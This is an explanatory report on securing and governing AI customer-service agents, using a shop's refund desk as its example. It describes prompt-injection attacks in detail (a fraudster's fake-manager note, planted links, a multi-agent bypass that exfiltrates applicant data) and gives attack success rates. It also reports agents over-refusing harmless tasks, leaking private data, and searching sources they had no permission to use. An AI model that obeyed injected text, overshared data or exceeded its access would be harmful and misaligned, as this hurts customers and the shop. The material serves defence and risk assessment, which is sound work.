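The tenets are more a design goal than a checklist. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all of them, and it plans demonstrations followed by a detailed practice guide. Existing building blocks include OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard that lets an agent act for a person while the system records both identities, and Rich Authorization Requests, which let the agent request permission for one action on one resource. Neither specifies what a person is allowed to delegate.

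Customers' own agents are the harder part of the problem, because a company can register the agents it runs but has no control over the ones its customers bring. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy. Identifying agents can also reduce privacy, since an agent that shows the same key to every website makes its owner easy to track. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where internet engineers were still discussing how to identify agents. She asks what identifying an agent means for the person behind it.

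### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies are applying the same idea to purchases through payment mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses two main kinds of mandate, depending on whether the customer is present at the time of purchase.

If the shopper is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs it to fix the items and the price, and the shopper signs the same basket on her own device. Her signature covers only that purchase, such as a $64 kettle from that shop. If she is away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as "a steel kettle, under $70, by Friday", and the agent may buy anything that meets them. In both cases the bank and the shop can check the signature later.

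Requiring a signed basket would have stopped Operator's purchase, because the agent could not have produced Fowler's signature. Signed conditions are more convenient but protect the customer less. An agent that buys a bad kettle for $69 has still kept to its mandate, and a customer who wrote a vague instruction has weaker grounds for complaint. Mandates also work only where the shop, the payment company and the agent all support them. An agent can bypass them by typing a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page.

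### What governments advise

The Australian agency published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, co-written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It says they should start small and extend an agent's access and autonomy as evidence accumulates. Until standards mature, they should also put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

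A strict reading of the guidance would rule out much of what companies already do. The shop's agent, for example, moves money and reads home addresses, which most people would call sensitive. The guidance makes more sense as a limit on each action. The agent may pay small refunds that staff can cancel, and a person handles the rest.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment so its mistakes can't spread), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* notes that the advice also covers monitoring and the ability to halt an agent quickly. Formal guidance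 will replace the interim advice.

Officials agree much more on restricting agents' access than on when people should oversee them. At a Washington conference in October 2026, a Customs and Border Protection adviser said a human always has to be in the loop. A security lead at the Agriculture Department doubted his agency could manage this at every step and preferred narrow privileges with continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. Evidence that reviewers catch few mistakes favours the second view for routine work. For rare, expensive actions, human review is still worthwhile.

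### The shop's rules

The shop can turn all this into a short list of rules, which the order system, the payment service and the scaffold enforce.

| Action | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Only orders of the customer who has signed in | None |
| Refund up to $200 | No more than the customer paid, once per item, to the original card, and $5,000 a day in total | None |
| Refund over $200 | The same checks on amount, item and card | A staff member approves each one |
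| Email a customer | Only to the address on the order, with the refund amount filled in by software | None, unless the customer mentions an injury or a safety fault |
| Change an address or a payment card | The agent has no tool for it | Staff do it themselves |
| Delete a record | The agent has no tool for it | Staff do it themselves |

If 1 refund in 20 exceeds $200, staff approve about 100 a month, or five each working day. At $1.50 a review, that costs $150, compared with $3,000 to review all 2,000 refunds. Five a day is also few enough for someone to read each one carefully.

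Because refunds can go only to the original card, a fraudster who takes control of the agent through prompt injection could make it pay refunds that nobody is owed, but could not send another customer's refund to himself. The daily limit would cap the shop's refund losses at $5,000 unless a staff member approved more.

The email row has the weakest limits. Software can lock the address and the amount, but it can't reliably judge the rest of the message. The agent could still promise a replacement that the shop doesn't stock, or fail to notice that "it gave me a bit of a tingle" describes an electric shock.

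## What happens when an agent reads text written to mislead it?

A fraudster buys a $30 toaster from the shop and writes that it arrived broken. He adds a note below the complaint in which he pretends to be the shop and tells its agent that a manager has approved a $200 refund. A member of staff would see at once that the customer wrote the note, but the agent might try to pay the refund.

### Why a message can work as a command

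The scaffold sends everything to the model as one stream of text, from the refund policy to the customer's message. Scaffolds usually insert markers to show where each part begins and who wrote it, and model providers train their models to give the shop's parts more weight than the customer's. But the markers are also text, and no software enforces the weighting the model learned in training. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a model will therefore follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches it, because it can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

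Willison, a programmer, named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally clean way to separate instructions from other text inside a language model, which is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language. The shop can't tell its agent to ignore every instruction in a message, since "please refund the card I paid with" is also an instruction.

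The fraudster's note is a direct injection, because the person dealing with the agent wrote it. In an indirect injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a product review. Indirect injection is usually worse for a shop, because the victim is an honest customer who may never see the planted text.

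### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an attacker can steal data through an agent. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to influence the agent, and a way to receive the data.

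An agent can leak information by many routes besides email. It can put stolen data in the address of an image it loads or a web page it opens, or in a link that it shows to a customer, who then clicks it. Willison writes that vendors have usually fixed their products by closing such routes, but they can't protect a user who combines tools from several companies.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

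- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change records or other systems, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, so the Rule of Two covers a fraudulent refund that steals money but no data, while the trifecta doesn't.

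The shop's agent has all three properties. The shop can't stop it from reading strangers' messages, and an agent with no access to orders could answer only general questions. Sending every refund to staff would bring back the 2,000 approvals a month. The shop therefore needs another way to validate refunds, and the fixed rules from the previous section are a reasonable candidate. They limit the fraudster to the $30 he spent on the toaster, which he could also have got by lying about the toaster.

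Those rules do much less against an indirect attack. If outside sellers write some of the shop's product descriptions, one of them could plant text that makes the agent add a link to a fake payment page when it emails a buyer. The email would go to the right person and state the right refund amount, and the buyer would probably trust it because it came from the shop. The shop could have software remove every link and phone number that isn't on its own list, or let the agent choose only from paragraphs that staff have written.

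Meta allows an agent to change properties partway through a session, provided the attack can't run from start to finish. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege.

### Training the model to resist

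Model providers can train a model on staged attacks to ignore planted instructions and carry on with its task. OpenAI writes these attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own test, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell to about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%.

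OpenAI also tested agents on a simulated message board filled with messages urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, followed these messages in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Training doesn't restrict what an agent may do, so in principle it prevents little useful work. OpenAI says its method preserves an agent's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but gives no figure. A model can still become too suspicious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark designed around prompt injection. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less in real use.

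Training a model to resist misleading text doesn't guarantee that it will, because resistance is a learned tendency and the next attack may be unlike anything in the training. Resistance can also weaken between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI saw weaker resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra to jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but a company that switches models should still repeat its injection tests.

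### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is a separate program that checks incoming text before the agent reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. The shop can add one without changing the model, so filters appeal to companies that rent their models from a provider.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and six other defences in simulated settings such as banking and travel. They first used a fixed attack from an existing benchmark. Then they had another model rewrite the attacks for six rounds, without telling it which defence it faced. Its only feedback was how often each version worked.

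With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, a filter called PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt. The same change raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against one called ProtectAI. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones are more resistant on their own. The fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a vendor who tests a filter on a strong model can credit the filter with the model's own resistance.

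PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text it needed. At the shop, such a filter might delete the sentence in which a customer explains what she wants.

Filters look for text that resembles an instruction, but an attacker doesn't always need to write one. If a user asks an agent to change her address to one she has typed out, the agent has little reason to follow instructions in anything else it reads. If she asks it to complete a to-do list on a web page, an attacker only needs to add an item to the list. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adapted attacks when the request specified the action and its details, and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside text. The shop should therefore give its agent a narrow job, such as deciding whether a message reports a damaged item, and never simply tell it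 to do what the customer asks.

Ma and colleagues, citing work by other researchers, report that many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them, with attack success rates returning to above 90% in some cases.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A builder can design an agent so that outside text never determines the agent's next action, rather than try to recognise attacks. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It splits the agent into a planning model that never reads untrusted text and a reading model that has no tools.

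At the shop, the planning model would receive a standing instruction to handle complaints under the refund policy, along with descriptions of the tools. From these it would write a short program that fetches the customer's message, has the reading model report which item the message concerns and whether it describes damage, and looks up the order. If the message describes damage and the order is recent, the program refunds the price on the order record. Otherwise it passes the case to staff.

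The reading model receives the message, including the fraudster's note, only after that. Whatever the note makes it write goes back to the program as a value, which the planning model never receives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the shop's policies before every tool call. One policy might block any email that would send private data to someone with no right to read it.

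The program exists before anyone opens the message, so the note can't add a step to it. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. The software enforces it, whether or not a model recognises the attack. The fraudster can still mislead the reading model into reporting damage to an intact toaster, which would get him his $30 back, but not $200 or a second refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, because it selects a path that the program already contains.

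CaMeL normally trusts the user's request, which suits a personal assistant. A shop's agent serves customers who may lie, so the shop has to write the trusted instruction itself and treat each customer's whole message as data.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. The planning model has to write the program without seeing the data, so it can't adjust the program when a record looks different from what it expected, and the builder has to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models. CaMeL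 is also much slower than a filter, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because it writes whole programs where an ordinary agent writes short tool calls.

A refund desk would probably lose less, because a few plans cover most requests. The shop's programmers could write those plans once and check them by hand.

Related designs reduce task completion less but offer weaker guarantees. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. It lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but 7.7% of attacks adapted to it still succeeded on GPT-4o-mini.

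| Defence | Ordinary tasks lost | Attacks that succeeded | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (GPT-6 Astra) | No figure | 0.21% in OpenAI's own test | None |
| Filter (PIGuard) | A quarter to a half | 0% when fixed, 28.0% when adapted | None |
| Restricted tool calls (Progent) | Up to 7 points | 7.7% when adapted | The agent can make only permitted calls, so the protection is as good as the list |
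| CaMeL | 21.6 points on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models | 0.2% when fixed, in systems of several agents | Outside text can't add steps to one agent's plan |

The attack rates come from different tests with different models, so the table can't rank the defences exactly. The shop can also combine defences, and any recent model it rents will already have some training against such attacks.

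CaMeL's guarantee breaks down when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages, with each running CaMeL separately. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent never acted on the planted instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as its user's trusted instruction. The messaging agent then also sent the applicants' details to an outside email address.

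The shop's three-agent refund desk would have the same vulnerability, because the first agent's summary of a customer's message becomes the second agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner can't see. The long-standing defense against SQL injection is similar. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and zero with the two channels. The extra channel lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The researchers used fixed attacks and switched off CaMeL's policy checks, so the results test only the protection of the agents' plans.

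### How often attacks succeed now

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, with a focus on agents. It sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST hopes a common vocabulary will help the people who write later standards, and it is taking comments until 18 December. A buyer should check the attacker's capabilities and knowledge first, because an attacker who can try 200 times, or who knows which defence the shop uses, will succeed much more often than one who gets a single try and doesn't know the defence.

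Anthropic and OpenAI both use a test that the security company Gray Swan runs with attacks from its public contests. The test estimates the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. The table combines the test results with one set of figures that VentureBeat reported for an agent that operates a computer.

| Model | Date | Test | Attempts | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
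| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Gray Swan | 1 | 3.1% |
| | | | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

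*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the July figures. Claude Opus 5 did best of the models compared, and the best model from another company was at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The September figure for GPT-6 Astra is not quite comparable with these. Alongside it, OpenAI reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 20.0% in July, so the attacks or the version of the model had probably changed.

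Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The model seems to resist almost any number of attempts in some scenarios and to fail quickly in others.

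Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but was easy to hijack when it operated a computer through its screen. Resistance to attacks during web browsing has improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

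A model that resists every attack in one test can still be vulnerable in another. GPT-5.5 fell for none of the 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, even without CaMeL, but attackers in Gray Swan's test succeeded 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's test is harder because it collects attacks from people competing to break current models, whereas the 949 attacks come from a public benchmark that dates from 2024. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one such competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Those results were published in March 2026, before Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

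The attacker decides how many attempts to make, and at a shop each attempt takes one message. If 20 fraudsters a month each tried 15 times, a 2.0% success rate per fraudster would let one through about every two and a half months, and an 8.5% rate would let through between one and two a month. Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that companies are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The shop should therefore expect an occasional success and limit what an attacker can gain from it, as its refund rules already do.

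## What does privacy require of an agent that can read and act?

An agent can spread a customer's personal data by doing its job carelessly, even without an attacker. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a home address or a remark in a complaint.

Agents tend to read more private data than people doing the same job. An employee who needs an order number searches the mailbox and opens one email, while an agent may read a hundred messages to find it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls this access to private messages unprecedented in scale in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). It adds that the other people in those conversations probably don't know an agent is involved. Agents that work through a computer's screen can read whatever the user could open. Copies of what they read may stay in the agent's memory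 and in the records of several companies.

Careful design can avoid much of this. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of checking whether one employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the list, along with everyone else's details, or ask the organiser a yes-or-no question. A person could make the same mistake, but an agent can also be shown less data than a person would see. Staff who open an order see the whole page, including the address, whereas the scaffold can hide the address from the model.

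### One refund, four companies

When the customer reports her cracked $64 kettle, the scaffold calls the model at least three times: to choose the order look-up, to write the refund request and to write the email. Each call contains all the text so far, so the model provider receives her message at least three times and her order record at least twice.

| Company | What the refund requires it to have | What it may end up with |
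|---|---|---|
| Shop | Her message, the order and the amount refunded | The same, plus the agent's notes and full logs |
| Agent builder | Nothing, if the shop runs the scaffold itself | The whole conversation and order record, if the builder runs it |
| Model provider | The complaint, the item, the price and the delivery date | Her name, home address and email, several times over |
| Payment service | The amount and a reference to the original payment | Her own words, if the agent copies them into the refund |

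It is easy to overlook the data an agent sends to the payment service. The refund tool may have a free-text field for the reason, and the model may fill it with whatever the customer wrote. If a customer wrote that the kettle gave her a shock and that she has a pacemaker, copying her message would give the payment company information about her heart condition. The shop can prevent this by replacing the free text with a short list of reasons, such as "damaged" or "not delivered".

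### Why secrecy is the wrong test

Whether such a disclosure is wrong depends on the context as well as on how sensitive the information is. Under the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient can reasonably share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

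*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an information flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes).

Secrecy is a poor guide to what an agent may share. The customer's neighbours, friends and courier all know her home address, so a rule that protects only secrets would not cover it. Under contextual integrity, the shop may give the address to the courier for delivery. It may not give it to another customer with the same name, because the recipient is wrong, or to the courier for advertising, because the terms are wrong. The pacemaker is very sensitive information, yet the agent should tell the staff who handle product injuries about it. A rule against ever sharing health details would block that message.

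The theory is less useful when people disagree about the norms. If a husband bought the kettle and his wife reports the fault, some couples would expect the shop to email him about it and others would not.

### Leaks with no attacker

Researchers have measured how often agents break clearer norms when nobody is trying to trick them. An early test, *PrivacyLens* (2024), moved from asking models about privacy to checking what they did. A GPT-4 agent worked through each scenario up to the last step, then each model under test took the final action, such as sending a message. Larger models and more careful prompts did not fix the leaks. The scenarios covered only general privacy norms in the United States.

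*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) had agents carry out 246 whole tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for programmers. Each task came with a chat, email or note that mixed useful details with private ones the task did not need. In one, an agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code and mentioned the absence in its public comment.

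The share of tasks in which an agent leaked sensitive information ranged from 10% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% with GPT-4o mini. With added instructions that explained what counted as sensitive and showed worked examples, GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36% to 9%, and the agents' task completion rates fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

Most of that improvement was on tasks that involved writing forum posts. Before the instructions, at least one model leaked on 162 of the 246 tasks, and afterwards on 73. Forum posts accounted for 71 of the 89 tasks that improved. On the other 150 tasks, which didn't involve forum posts, the count fell only from 73 to 55. On the 42 tasks that involved sending a message through a shop's contact form, the closest match to customer service, it fell from 22 to 16.

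Zharmagambetov and colleagues also compared what models say about privacy with what they do. When asked whether it could share a private detail, GPT-4o gave the right answer 92% of the time, but it kept such details private in only 64% of tasks. The paper treats this gap as general, but its comparison uses figures that match the agents' task-completion scores. If the privacy scores from the main results are used instead, the gap nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo and reverses for the two Llama models. A shop should still test what its agent does, since a model's answers can overstate or understate how well it protects private details.

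AgentDAM also has a conceptual weakness. *PrivacyFlow* points out that the benchmark counts any use of a sensitive detail as a leak, regardless of who receives it, so it measures how sparingly agents use sensitive data more than whether they respect contextual integrity.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, follows the theory more closely. It has 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and specifies for each task which people should not receive which details. It includes a detail only if a model judged sharing it wrong in each of three roles, which ranged from strict to relaxed about privacy. This removes disputed cases like the husband's kettle. In one task, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record when updating a hiring manager on a job candidate.

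| Model and scaffold | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

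These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers rewrote the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, and kept only those on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The comparisons are more informative. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so task completion did not predict how often an agent leaked. Moving Claude Opus 5 to another scaffold raised its leak rate by 11 points, so privacy, like reliability, depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

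The five-run column shows that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46% of tasks. If each run of each task had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking, the figure would have been 86%. The leaks therefore cluster on particular tasks, and a team that repeats its tests can find and fix many of them.

Agents protect data that looks sensitive much better than data that doesn't. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details in the tasks, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. An agent at the shop might protect a customer's card number but still tell her colleague what she ordered for his surprise party.

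Another 2026 test, *CI-Work*, gave workplace agents a mix of essential and sensitive information to draw on, and their violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. Agents that passed on more of what the recipient needed also tended to leak more, although the correlation was only moderate, about 0.4.

### What an agent remembers

An agent with memory can leak what a customer told it long after she has forgotten saying it. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests for this by storing details about invented people in a model's memory and having the model do tasks for them, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each pair of detail and task has a label for whether sharing would be appropriate, since a medical history may belong in one letter but not another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading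 models wrongly disclosed up to 69% of the details the benchmark checks.

Privacy leaks accumulate as an agent does more tasks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26% of protected details at least once after 48 tasks. Training on contextual judgement kept the figure below 5%. Other kinds of training can make privacy worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning for helpfulness, brought up a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers who fine-tune an agent's model on friendly support conversations should therefore repeat their privacy tests afterwards.

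The shop can avoid most of this by storing very little. A note such as "kettle refunded 3 November, arrived cracked" is enough to prevent a second refund. A summary of the whole conversation might also record that the customer is getting divorced, and the agent could mention it in an email next spring. The AEPD recommends separating memory by purpose, case and user, so that one customer's details can't appear in another's conversation. It also recommends expiry dates and a way to switch memory off.

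Instructions protect privacy less well than limiting the data an agent can access. *GapLeak* (2026) found that telling agents to use only the data they needed reduced disclosure only partly, because they could still access the other data, and it lowered their success rate. An agent that lacked information searched for it in sources it had no permission to use. The shop's order system, which already returns only the signed-in customer's orders, can also leave out the address.

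### What the law asks of the shop

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes many of these precautions legal duties. The UK has its own version, and the EU's AI Act adds further duties. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller for its refunds, and the agent builder and the model provider are normally its processors. The GDPR requires a contract that binds each processor to the shop's instructions. A provider that used the conversations for its own purposes, such as training its next model, would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal justification.

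An agent that picks its own tools complicates these roles, because it can bring in companies the shop has never heard of. The AEPD treats the agent as a means the controller has chosen, and asks what role each outside service would have had if a person had used it. If the agent gets a courier's opening hours from a website without revealing who the question is about, the website has no data protection role. A translation service that receives a complaint with the customer's name in it is a processor, so the shop needs a contract with it before the agent sends anything. A kettle manufacturer that receives an injury report and investigates it for its own purposes is probably a controller in its own right.

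The shop has to decide which services its agent may use before the agent chooses one, because it must tell customers who receives their data and can't name companies the agent hasn't found yet. The AEPD therefore suggests a list of approved services. It also warns that an agent might accept a website's terms or consent to tracking on someone's behalf, which would create new legal relationships without anybody noticing.

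Purpose limitation means collecting data for a stated purpose and not reusing it for an incompatible one. A shop that collected complaints to settle refunds would need a new justification, and would have to tell customers, before its agent could use them for marketing. In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks. "Helping customers" would cover almost anything, whereas "deciding and paying refunds" gives the shop a standard to check each look-up against.

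Privacy limits also apply to model providers. The Irish regulator disclosed on 4 December 2026 that several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. It told them this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

Data minimisation, the duty to use only the data a purpose requires, applies to each step of a job as well as to the whole job. In the AEPD's example of an agent that answers email, checking a reply's grammar doesn't require the recipient's name, while sending the reply requires the name but no analysis of the reply's contents. Similarly, the model that decides on a refund needs the price and the delivery date, and the email software needs the address.

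Health data and a few other special categories have stricter protection, and customers volunteer such data. The shop never asked about the pacemaker, but once its agent has read the message, the shop needs a specific legal ground to keep or use that detail. The simplest course is to pass the case to the safety staff and keep the detail out of the agent's memory.

The GDPR requires a company to do a data protection impact assessment when a use of data is likely to pose a high risk. The assessment is a written analysis of how that use could harm people and what the company will do about it. The AEPD says that adopting an agent doesn't always trigger this requirement, but that a company with an existing assessment should review it. A shop whose agent reads home addresses and writes to strangers would be wise to do an assessment even if the GDPR doesn't require it.

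### When the agent says no

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, lists lasting consequences for someone's circumstances and exclusion or discrimination among the signs of a significant effect. Refusing a single refund for a kettle probably doesn't qualify, though a customer with a legal right to the money might argue otherwise. Closing her account because the agent classified her as a fraudster is much more likely to qualify.

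Until 5 February 2026, UK law banned such automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. It now generally allows them as long as companies provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Letting the agent approve refunds but send every refusal to staff would satisfy either version at little cost. If the agent proposed refusing 1 request in 50, staff would review 200 a month at a cost of $300. The AEPD expects the reviewer to have the authority to overturn the decision, the relevant information and enough time, so a clerk who approves 97% of what appears on the screen would do little to meet that standard.

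### What regulators have yet to settle

Most of this guidance applies existing rules to agents, and detailed rules for agents are still to come. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO's January report is early thinking, not formal guidance. In October the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, some of which reportedly involved agents bypassing protections. Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance will follow in spring 2027.

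The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, has so far concentrated on training data and anonymity. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover data that companies collect from websites to train models, but they also say that roles need case-by-case analysis, which is the AEPD's approach to agents. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, had examined five companies' agent launches by September. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the only theme it could identify so far was a continuing lack of clarity about how the products used personal data.

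### Full logs or little data

The shop can use logs to investigate its agent's mistakes, but they also contain copies of the data it should limit under data minimisation. At 10,000 conversations a month, a year of complete logs would hold 120,000, any of which could contain an address or a diagnosis. Keeping the logs for only 30 days would cut the number a thief could take to about 10,000.

The AEPD recommends recording an agent's inputs, intermediate steps and settings so that people can reproduce its decisions, but warns that companies could use the same records to monitor staff and customers. If one model serves several parts of a business, its logs also collect everybody's data in one place. The AEPD therefore suggests that shared components such as the model record only each request's source and type, and that the company store the content in a separate log for each purpose, with its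 own rules.

The GDPR sets no fixed number of days, so the shop has to choose its periods and justify them. A reasonable plan might look like this.

| Record | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Customer number, time, tool, record opened, amount, result of each rule, model version | 2 years |
| Conversations | The text, with card numbers and addresses removed | 30 days, or until a dispute ends |
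| Refusals and refunds over $200 | Everything needed to reproduce the decision | 1 year |
| Model provider's copy | No content once the reply is finished | Not kept |

The plan gives up some accountability. After 30 days, the shop could show that the agent refunded $64 and that the amount passed every check, but not what in the message led the model to treat the kettle as broken. Keeping fuller records of refusals and large refunds preserves the detail for the decisions people are most likely to challenge.

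A customer's right to have her data erased can also conflict with a log that nobody can alter. The shop can reconcile the two by putting only a customer number in the tamper-evident log and keeping names in a separate file, where it can delete them. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for records a company needs to defend a legal claim.

Redaction means removing or replacing personal details before data goes to another company. Software can do this reliably for data with a fixed format, such as a card number or the name field in an order record. Free text is harder. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a model strip private details from the data before the agent read it, and the results were poor. Redacting too much is also a problem. If a filter deleted the mention of the electric shock, the agent would treat a dangerous kettle as merely cracked.

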